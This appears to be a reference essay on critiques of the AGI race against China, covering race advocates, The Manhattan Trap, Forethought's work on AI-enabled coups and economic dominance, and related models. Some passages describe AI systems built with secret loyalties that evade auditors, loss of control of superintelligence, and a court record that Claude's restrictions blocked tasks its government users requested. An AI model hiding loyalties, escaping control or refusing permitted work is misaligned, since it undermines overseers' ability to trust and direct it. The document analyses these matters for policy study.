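# Critiques of the AGI race against China as imperial concentration of power

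## The argument for beating China to superintelligence

The AGI race is the competition, chiefly between the United States and China, to build artificial intelligence that matches or surpasses humans at most mental work. Many American officials, legislators and company executives believe the United States and its allies must win it. Critics respond that winning would itself concentrate power dangerously, both over other countries and inside the winning one. Some call this prospect imperial, while others avoid the word and write about power concentration or the end of liberal democracy.

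Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. ASI might follow AGI quickly through an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast AI progress that results from AI systems doing the work of improving AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the current role of coding agents at AI developers as a possible early stage of this.

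The first state to reach artificial superintelligence (ASI) might gain a decisive military advantage, meaning a lead large enough to defeat any rival military, including by disabling its nuclear deterrent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's broader term, decisive strategic advantage, covers technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, which can include economic power and control of information as well as arms. Power concentration can be international, where one state or bloc gains power over all others, or domestic, where a few people inside a state gain power over everyone else in it. Race advocates, who argue that the US and its allies must reach AGI or ASI before China, write mostly about what Beijing would do with such power.

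### The premises

In its fullest form the argument runs as follows.

1. The first state to build ASI gains a decisive military advantage over every state without it.
2. China will seek ASI and could get there first.
3. A Chinese government with ASI could make its rule at home permanent and impose its will abroad.
4. No treaty would reliably stop either side from racing ahead.
5. The United States and its democratic allies must therefore build ASI first.

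Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out every one of these steps in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His case for the first step is that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might give as great an advantage. He expects this advantage to hold even against nuclear powers, because better sensors could find their submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage their launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors.

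Iraq, however, had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War provides no evidence about the hardest part of the claim. Katzke and Futerman point out that the first step holds only if the jump in capability comes too fast for rivals to keep pace and neutralises a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Analysts dispute both conditions. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such attacks even if an ASI planned them, and others who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

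Aschenbrenner makes the second step more conditional than later slogans suggest. He argues that China could make adequate chips, build power stations faster than the United States, and steal the algorithms or finished models from poorly guarded American laboratories, and that it would do so "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) came to take AGI seriously. Two years later, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint to beat China could help draw it into the race.

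The third step concerns how a dictator could keep power. Past dictators could fall to coups and revolts because they relied on people who might disobey. Aschenbrenner imagines robotic soldiers and police programmed for perfect obedience, with AI systems that examine each citizen for dissent. He also contrasts AI treaties with the arms control of the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads and neither could gain much by cheating. With ASI, a few months of secret work might give one side a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman grant most of this for the sake of argument and conclude that the same premises make a race self-defeating.

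### From essay to government policy

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a gentler version of the argument in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposes an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies secures the AI supply chain, scales up quickly, and delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would then use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support it. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. He hopes the result will be an "eternal 1991", alluding to the Soviet Union's dissolution that year and to Francis Fukuyama's thesis that liberal democracy had triumphed for good.

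A month later the argument reached Congress. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) advises Congress on relations with China, and its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, a reference to the wartime project that built the atomic bomb. According to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, this was the first of 32 recommendations, and the Commission wanted the Pentagon to give the project its highest priority rating. The Commission also proposed long-term funding for AI, cloud and data center companies. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the Commission's assessment that the two countries were "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology.

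The recommendation was more drastic than American policy at the time. Katzke and Futerman observed in December 2024 that most of Washington wanted a general technological advantage over China, which need not include a race to ASI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 largely fits that description. Winning in this sense largely means getting the world to use American products. The plan promised to remove regulatory barriers to American AI and to promote the export of the "American AI technology stack", meaning the chips, models and software that other countries would build on.

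In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei attacks one use of that idea, selling advanced chips to China for the sake of market share. He compares this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. Race advocates thus disagree about what they are trying to win, so a critic's answer to the Commission may not address the Action Plan.

Political support for the race is nonetheless broad. Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) found it in both parties, as did Quaggin's *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (2026) at a congressional hearing in June 2026. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The US-China commission's latest annual report, from November 2026, makes 30 recommendations and concentrates on AI, chips and data security, according to Radio Free Asia's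 *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2028

The most developed current statement of the case is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper subtitled "Two scenarios for global AI leadership". It appeared on 14 May 2026, while Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating export controls (The Decoder, *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*). Anthropic itself competes with the Chinese laboratories whose access to chips it wants to restrict.

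The argument starts with compute, the supply of advanced chips on which developers train and run AI. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese firm Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Yet Chinese models trailed American ones by only months. Anthropic credits Chinese talent but attributes the small gap to two workarounds. Chinese laboratories gain access to restricted chips by smuggling them or renting foreign data centers, and they carry out "distillation attacks", in which thousands of fraudulent accounts collect an American model's answers to train another model to imitate it.

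Anthropic believes democracies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington closes these routes. In the first scenario, they have that lead by 2028, China does not match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030, and the world economy depends on American AI. In the second scenario, the routes stay open, Chinese models come within a few months of the frontier, and cheap Chinese systems spread through poorer countries and give Beijing influence there.

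Anthropic's main argument for why this matters so much is that AI could automate repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch, arrest and punish, which has limited what they could do. Powerful AI may remove that need. The paper cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric records and surveillance of communications, and China's sale of such tools to other autocrats. The Xinjiang record makes it credible that China intends to use AI for repression. The claim that future systems could replace the enforcers altogether is a forecast. It also isn't specific to China, because any government that no longer needed its enforcers' consent would be free of the same limit.

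Anthropic also argues that a lead is good for safety, because close competition pressures companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments hesitate to regulate. Aschenbrenner had already argued that a country two years ahead could use part of its lead to pause and make its systems safe, but one only two months ahead could not. A lead helps in this way only if the leader uses it to slow down. In Anthropic's favoured scenario the gap is still growing in 2028, and the American companies at the frontier would presumably keep competing with one another.

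There is little evidence for the related claim that talks with China on AI safety go best when the United States has a large advantage. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations, and that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for defeating safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. These figures suggest that Chinese safeguards are weaker, but they don't show whether Beijing concedes more when it is behind. Aschenbrenner does offer a precedent, the nuclear nonproliferation regime, which American power backed, but the stable arms control he describes in the same chapter was a bargain between near equals.

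Unlike the argument of 2024, Anthropic's 2028 paper warns that the word "race" suggests a finish line, after which one side has conclusively won, and it expects an ongoing contest instead. Without a finish line, the Manhattan Project analogy loses the all-or-nothing premise it depends on, and there is no moment at which the leader could safely stop. The paper also describes a process that might still produce a winner, in which more compute yields better algorithms, better models help to build their successors, and the lead attracts allies who strengthen it. Aschenbrenner thought that a couple of years' lead on superintelligence would mean "complete dominance". A month after the 2028 paper, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likened a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. Anthropic calls its proposed lead a deterrent, but it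 is close to the size that race advocates have called decisive.

### What the lead is for

Race advocates describe a US lead first of all as protection against attack and coercion, but their further aims differ. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. China would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of noninterference in its affairs, with the Communist Party still in power, in exchange for accepting rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous weapons.

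*Machines of Loving Grace* goes further. The coalition's declared purpose includes promoting democracy, and it would isolate its worst adversaries until giving up the competition was better for them than facing a superior foe. Amodei also writes that democracies could "win the information war" by providing channels of information and AI services that autocratic governments cannot block. Dissidents everywhere might carry an AI adviser with the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. Amodei thinks propaganda would probably be unnecessary and expects a long struggle with no assured result. He hopes that superior AI will help change how autocracies are governed while democracies also hold military superiority, though he does not propose conquering China or installing a government there.

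Amodei is blunter about means in the January 2026 essay. He wants democracies' intelligence services to have AI they can use to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also raises a stronger position one might hold, which is that autocracy is simply unacceptable once powerful AI exists. In the more restrained 2028 paper, Anthropic writes of deterring aggression and gaining leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. It hopes for peaceful relations and does not call for regime change, but it wants the leading AI systems to make repression harder for authoritarian states.

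By June 2026 the plan included rules for coalition members. *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes a coalition of sovereign states, each with full authority over its own affairs, but requires members to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. Members share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. The coalition would "contain and outcompete" governments that remain committed to repression. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* found Cold War logic in this. The physicist Max Tegmark had been harsher about the original entente, writing in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that some people privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". Tegmark names no speakers, so the remark is weak evidence of anyone's intentions. The published texts are better evidence, and their positions range from leaving the Chinese system alone to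 helping it break down.

Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei assumes that the winner will be harmless. Aschenbrenner writes that anyone with superintelligence would find it hard to resist crushing opposition, and he relies on the example of the American Constitution's framers. In his January essay, Amodei ranks the democracies that lead in AI second only to the CCP among those who might misuse it to seize power, and he also lists AI companies. AI weapons and surveillance require so few people that a government could bypass the safeguards that now keep its army and intelligence services from turning on the public. In his June essay, Amodei proposes remedies that include a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, possibly an off switch for such weapons that judges would control, and checks on companies, citing the East India Company as a warning.

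Nearly all of these restraints would have to come from institutions inside the winning country, which its government and AI companies might by then be able to ignore. Amodei also proposes an international taboo on the worst abuses. But a taboo needs someone to enforce it, and the strategy aims for a military superiority that no outsider could challenge. Race advocates have explained at length why nobody could restrain Beijing if it held such a lead, and their reasoning seems to apply to Washington too.

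## The Manhattan Trap: why the winner's own democracy would be at risk

Katzke and Futerman published *The Manhattan Trap* in December 2024, a month after the US-China commission asked Congress for a Manhattan Project for AGI. Their critique starts from the race advocates' own premises, that ASI would bring a decisive military advantage and that states understand this, act rationally and care most about their own survival. If both premises hold, Katzke and Futerman argue, a race risks war and loss of control over the ASI, and even a successful American project would probably end liberal democracy in the United States.

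This method limits whom the argument can persuade. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, can reject the first premise. Katzke and Futerman agree that rivals would keep rough military parity in that case, but add that there would be no reason to race to ASI. Their critique therefore applies to Aschenbrenner and the commission, but hardly to the Action Plan.

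War is the first danger. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent might strike data centers and chip factories before the ASI was ready, hoping to keep the conflict small. Better security around American AI could make such a strike more likely, because a rival that could not steal the technology would have more reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over seemingly harmless research, but think an attack would become more likely if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way.

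Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely humans are to lose control of an ASI. They argue that the danger is greater if the first premise is true. A system that could defeat the strongest armies would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and gaining such a lead would probably require progress so fast that researchers would have little time to develop safeguards.

### From foreign armies to domestic checks

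The third danger, to American democracy, remains even if the United States avoids war and keeps control of the ASI. A small group would direct the system, perhaps a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment, though race advocates write as if the country as a whole would own it. A system that can defeat China's military can also defeat any force inside the United States. The group would therefore have the same advantage over its fellow citizens that the country had over its rivals, and a coup would be much more likely to succeed.

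A shorter version of the paper, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), applies this to the branches of the US government. James Madison expected ambition to counteract ambition, with each branch strong enough to resist the others. The article argues that Congress could not meaningfully oversee an agency that controlled an ASI, that courts could not enforce rulings against it, and that the limits on executive power would become "merely advisory".

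The United States had the atomic bomb to itself from 1945 to 1949, and its constitution survived. A president who wanted to arrest judges or spy on the opposition would still have needed soldiers and officials, whereas an ASI might do this work without them. Katzke and Futerman want an ASI to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, just as we might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders, but they doubt that this would be enough. If no institution could effectively limit so much power, the best available outcome might be an enlightened despotism.

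A race would also leave less time to design such limits. Katzke and Futerman expect a government to develop ASI quickly and secretly, without public input. They also argue that the government could not hide the project from China. These claims are compatible because a foreign intelligence service can detect a huge data center without knowing who inside it gives the orders, which is what citizens would most need to know. The AI Frontiers article warns that the new power structure would already exist by the time the public understood.

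Much of the case depends on this point about haste. The power of an ASI that acted only with the consent of several independent institutions would not automatically belong to a small group. Katzke and Futerman give reasons to think that a country in a race would not stop to build such an arrangement, but they do not show that it is impossible or estimate how likely a coup would be. Their stronger statements, that a successful project would "likely" undermine democracy, go further than their argument supports.

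*The Manhattan Trap* agrees with race advocates that a world dominated by the United States is preferable to one dominated by China or Russia, provided that the United States stays liberal and democratic. Its main concern is the concentration of power within the United States, which could defeat the purpose of winning. It doesn't call American dominance imperial.

### The trust dilemma

Race advocates could accept all three dangers and still say that the United States has no choice, since China will race anyway. That would be correct in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman argue that ASI presents a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but would rather race if the other does.

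They illustrate this with a table of payoffs, which contains an apparent error. Read in the usual order, with the row player's payoff first, it gives 2 to a state that restrains itself while its rival races, and 0 to the rival. Restraint would then be the better choice in every case and there would be no dilemma. The text describes the opposite situation, so the two numbers need to change places:

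| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

Suppose the United States thinks China will restrain itself with probability *p*. American restraint is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better when 10*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, so *p* must be above 1/9. A government that saw only a 12% chance of its rival holding back should therefore hold back too. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still sustain a treaty.

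The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If that value is *T* and the other payoffs stay the same, the required confidence is 1/(11 − *T*). It rises to 1/2 when *T* is 9 and to 1, or certainty, when *T* is 10. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state would race even if it knew its rival would not.

Katzke and Futerman chose their numbers for illustration, and another example in the same paper is much less encouraging. In it, the United States is on the verge of ASI and sees a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and a 20% chance that China will build ASI if it does not. It considers both outcomes equally disastrous, so it goes ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would not build ASI. The example leaves out war and domestic power concentration, which would make going ahead less attractive. Even so, the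 trust a treaty needs could lie almost anywhere between the thresholds in the two examples.

### Leaders who would gain from winning

The table also treats each state as a single player. Citizens may lose their democracy if their government wins, which lowers the value of racing alone for them. A president or general who expects to control the ASI might see the same outcome as a reward. War and loss of control would threaten this leader too, so sole victory might still be worth no more than 10 to them. But a rise from 2 to 9 would already increase the confidence required from 11% to 50%, and above 10 no inspection regime would help.

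The most serious objection to using domestic power concentration as a reason for restraint is that the prospect of such power may tempt the people it should deter. The danger also gives China less reason for restraint, because its leaders already hold concentrated power and have no liberal democracy to lose.

Katzke and Futerman could partly answer this objection by pointing out that few people in any government would end up in command of the ASI. Legislators, judges and most generals would lose influence, and even a ruler might fear that a company or a rival faction would seize the system. Whether the third danger deters a race therefore depends on who makes the decision and who they expect to be in charge afterwards. A legislature debating openly would be more likely to choose restraint than a few officials deciding in secret, but a race encourages governments to decide in secret.

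### Telling a superintelligence project from ordinary AI

A treaty also requires each side to know whether the other is complying. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and the technology is not deeply embedded in the economy and armed forces. Otherwise, inspectors must look so closely that they learn other secrets. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general fails both tests, but they think an ASI project would pass them because it would need enormous data centers and nobody would yet depend on its product.

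The premise fits a secret government laboratory better than it fits today's AI industry. The leading models are general-purpose commercial products, and developers use the coding agents they sell to help build the next generation. These products could gradually develop into ASI, with useful systems entering the economy at every stage. A project's size is not a reliable sign of its purpose. The AI Frontiers article notes that investors promised between $100 billion and $500 billion for Stargate, a private data center venture, compared with about $30 billion in today's money for the original Manhattan Project. Satellites can find data centers this large, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are running existing models for customers or training new ones.

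Negotiators could avoid the problem of purpose by limiting the largest training runs for everyone. Katzke and Futerman come close to this when they recommend that a treaty target frontier general-purpose systems. Such a limit would burden companies more than they suggest, because it would restrict their main products. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make ASI possible on widely accessible hardware in the long run. A treaty might therefore delay ASI, but it would be harder to agree on and maintain than the trust dilemma alone implies.

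### Whether democracies can bind themselves

Race advocates can also reply that a democracy could win and still limit its own power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, for example, Amodei supports arming democracies with AI "carefully and within limits". He compares them to an immune system, which a body needs but which can turn against it. He worries most about autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and an AI strategist that he calls a "virtual Bismarck".

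Amodei's rule, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, is that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". Autonomous weapons are a difficult case because they could also defend a country such as Ukraine or Taiwan. According to The Decoder, he mainly worries that they would leave too few "fingers on the button". Katzke and Futerman fear much the same thing, but Amodei sees no alternative to arming democracies, so he relies on limits.

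Within weeks of the essay, his company was in a dispute over two such limits. Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that on 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk", and the Pentagon then ordered its removal within 180 days. OpenAI had made an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government first moved against Anthropic.

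Courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes her conclusion that officials wanted "to make a public example" of the company and had no real basis for expecting sabotage. She barred enforcement of the measures, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

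On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had repeatedly stopped it from performing tasks government users requested (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). It held that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term and had not retaliated against speech. The judges wrote that it was for the President and the Secretary of War to balance the risks.

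On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

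The dispute gives some support to both sides. Anthropic's contract proved a weak restraint, since the government could penalise the company and turn to a competitor. Yet Anthropic could sue, and one judge ruled against the government while the military was already using the technology. The Pentagon's position can also be defended on democratic grounds, since voters did not elect Anthropic's executives and a company's veto over military policy would be another form of concentrated power. Legislation would be a better way to set limits than a contract. The dispute does not test the hardest part of Katzke and Futerman's argument, which concerns a government that no longer needs to obey the courts.

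### Dominance over other countries

*The Manhattan Trap* barely discusses how American dominance would affect the rest of the world. It treats China's fear of subordination mainly as a reason China might attack. Other critics address what Aschenbrenner calls "AGI realism", the view that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead. They draw on the study of international relations, and most of them worry more about instability than injustice.

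One argument is that a dominant state encourages others to unite against it. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz favoured a world of two great powers partly because each could watch and respond to the other. Another argument is that military superiority has rarely made others obey. At the height of its relative power in the 1990s, the United States withdrew from Somalia and failed to prevent India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. It later spent $2.3 trillion on the war in Afghanistan, but the Taliban returned to power.

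American leadership after 1945 also depended on trade, alliances and institutions that other countries considered legitimate. A government that guarded its AI lead through isolation and economic nationalism could weaken those ties until the threat of force was its main source of influence. Its leadership would then look much more like an empire, although writers in this debate usually use the word "hegemony".

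ASI may change more than these precedents suggest. In the 1990s Russia still had a nuclear deterrent, and American presidents had to justify casualties to voters. A decisive military advantage would remove the first constraint, and robotic forces might remove the second. Amodei writes that if one country's military alone owned powerful AI, a war with other countries would be like one between humans and mice. Those countries' safety would then depend on the winner's internal politics. Katzke and Futerman prefer an American-led world only if the United States stays liberal, so if they are right about the domestic danger, they lose their reason for preferring it.

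### What later papers kept

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) develops the claim that restraint can serve a state's own interest. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The outcome depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is and how much harm an uncontrolled ASI would do. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma is one of four possible situations. In the other three, both states pause, both race, or the leader pauses while the weaker state races to catch up.

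The paper's formulas give two thresholds for equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with technological uncertainty at the low setting of 0.1. Mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from losing control would be about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. A state would pause while its rival raced only if the harm were about 8.9 times that value. Between these thresholds the states face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back only if it expected the other to do the same.

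These calculations do not include domestic power concentration. Roussel and colleagues summarise *The Manhattan Trap* as an argument about war and loss of control, and they count a safe victory as a full gain for the winning state. They acknowledge as a limitation that a country's political actors play "nested games", and that a ruling party trying to keep power may act against the nation's long-term interest.

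Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) name three main risks of a race: losing it, provoking a war and losing control of ASI. They spend only one sentence on the danger that an American monopoly could empower "*internal* dictators", citing Katzke and Futerman. Loss of control is easier to fit into an argument about national interest because it threatens rulers and citizens alike. Domestic power concentration sets rulers against citizens, and a model that treats each country as one player cannot represent that conflict.

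## Forethought on how one country or one group could dominate the world

Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, has written at length about this conflict between rulers and citizens. Its researchers fear that a few people could take over the leading country and then use its lead to dominate everyone else. They use the terms "power concentration", "coups" and "world domination" rather than "empire".

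In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if the West merged its competing AGI developers, as a new Manhattan Project might. The merged project would have no Western rival with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone outside it would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the US government, because a president can give one project more attention than each of several.

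Rules could offset some of this, for example by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. Hadshar and Davidson think such rules would be weaker than competition, because a competing company that keeps its best model to itself loses customers, while a monopoly would only be breaking a policy it may be able to change.

Forethought concludes that centralising Western AI development is "probably net bad" but is very unsure. Centralisation might not lengthen the lead over China, because China could respond by merging its own developers and trying harder to steal American models. The conclusion depends heavily on how one ranks the dangers. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, below 10%. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher might accept more concentrated power to end racing between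 Western companies.

### How a few people could take over a state

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) identifies three things that could help a small group seize power: AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leaders, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

Open loyalty matters because, as Katzke and Futerman argue, a ruler with obedient machines no longer needs willing soldiers and officials. Forethought adds that such machines could be in place before anyone plans a coup. During a crisis, an army might hurriedly replace soldiers with robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. If nobody had decided which takes priority, the robots might later carry out an illegal order.

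Secret loyalties could start inside an AI company. Once AI systems do the research, a chief executive could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her alone. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, and the armed forces would eventually buy systems descended from it. Outside auditors might miss the loyalty because their AI would be weaker than the company's. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but Forethought describes today's deception as basic and easy to discover, so the danger depends on concealment improving faster than detection.

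A group with exclusive access to superhuman AI could design weapons or hack the army's robots without relying on employees who might raise the alarm. It would not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene. If the country was also far ahead of the rest of the world in AI, the group would inherit that lead and might extend its rule abroad.

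Forethought recommends independent audits for secret loyalties, several suppliers for military AI, and a rule that no one person may direct enough of it to stage a coup. It believes these measures could make the risk very low, but acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of them. They would have to be in place before anyone became powerful enough to ignore them.

### Outgrowing everyone else

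A country might also gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson examines whether the leader in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output.

When all economies grow at the same steady rate, their shares of world output stay the same. AGI could change this, especially if it automates physical as well as mental work, as Davidson assumes. An economy could then use its output to build more workers, in the form of AI systems and robots, and they would produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy became larger. Davidson represents this with the equation

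Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k sets how strongly size affects growth. At any moment the growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. With k = 1/1800, two economies that start at 60 and 40 develop as follows:

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
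| 15 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 27 | 600 | 100 | 86% |

The smaller economy takes 15 years to reach 60, where the larger one began, and stays exactly 15 years behind. But that delay produces a much larger gap in size once growth is fast. By year 27, the larger economy is growing at 33% a year and the smaller one at less than 6%.

The equation gives infinite output in year 30, so it can only describe growth before physical limits slow it. Davidson also notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much. For one country to produce almost everything, output would have to double every couple of years.

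Trade makes this harder, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. Suppose the United States starts with 25% of world output and stops trading, while other countries keep trading with each other. With the same value of k, its share falls to 7% by year 20. A country or bloc that stops trading with the rest of the world therefore needs to start with more than half of world output.

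Davidson thinks an AI lead could take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold with industrialisation. A similar gain would raise the ratio of American output to everyone else's from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 70% of the total. The comparison is loose because the British figures cover 1500 to 1900, when Britain was also acquiring an empire.

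The United States and its allies together already have more than half of world GDP. Forethought puts the shares at about 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for Britain, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia. These add up to 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if Canada left.

No country can make everything it needs on its own, especially advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. Each country's share of world output would stay the same, and an economy that doubled every year would soon recover. A leading country that could withstand such a break could also threaten one to get better terms.

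Members of a dominant bloc would also have reason to worry about one another. If 51 of 100 equal economies could leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology such as democracy might hold the bloc together, and that a single country could rely on its government to prevent a split.

A company could in principle outgrow the world too. Suppose it had the only frontier AI for nine months and owned $1 trillion of robots and factories that doubled every month. It would end up with $512 trillion of physical capital, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Davidson first expected a doubling to take about a year, and judged the scenario unlikely. He later found it more plausible, because AI might be far beyond AGI by the time the company began.

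### Whether others could copy the leader

Davidson considers technological diffusion the strongest objection. A leader has to invent each technology, while others can copy it, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States. AI has also spread this way. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 made similar systems much easier to build, and DeepSeek copied and improved on American training techniques for its R1 model. Chips and robots would also be hard to protect because buyers can take them apart.

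Commerce would speed this up. AI that can design better robots still needs factories, materials and workers to build them, and most of these are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI directing German workers in German factories. The new robots would be in Germany and could build more robots there. Washington could ban the sale of AI for this work, but American companies would lose revenue and perhaps customers to Chinese competitors.

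Forethought therefore concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop diffusion. A group that had staged a coup might manage this by using obedient AI to run the government and the economy. Davidson thinks a more likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their chip export controls to leave authoritarian countries behind. Anthropic defends export controls as a way to gain a lead and deter aggression, but a bloc that kept tightening them could end up dominating the world economy.

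Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, modelled when a temporary lead in AGI would last. A leader and a follower differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Better AI encourages wider use, which generates experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for hardware. Diffusion works against all this. If hardware is plentiful and technology still diffuses, the lead grows when

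βρ > λₓλ𝓏

β measures how strongly wider use improves the technology, and ρ measures how strongly better technology widens its use. The two λ terms are the rates at which the gaps in technology and use would change without these two effects, and both are negative when the gaps tend to close. If each gap would shrink by about 20% a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.09, so the leader would pull away even while others copied it.

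Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. The two economies converged in about a fifth of them, while in about half the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. These shares are not probabilities, and Sytsma warns against reading the results as a forecast. The study drew the parameter λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. When this parameter is above zero, a technological lead reinforces itself, as in an intelligence explosion, so about 2,500 of the runs would have assumed an intelligence explosion from the start.

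Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. The other 82 came from the remaining 1,500 or so runs, in which diffusion tended to narrow the technology gap. Only about one in 18 of these remaining runs produced a hundredfold gap, so Davidson's objection holds up well in this model unless there is an intelligence explosion.

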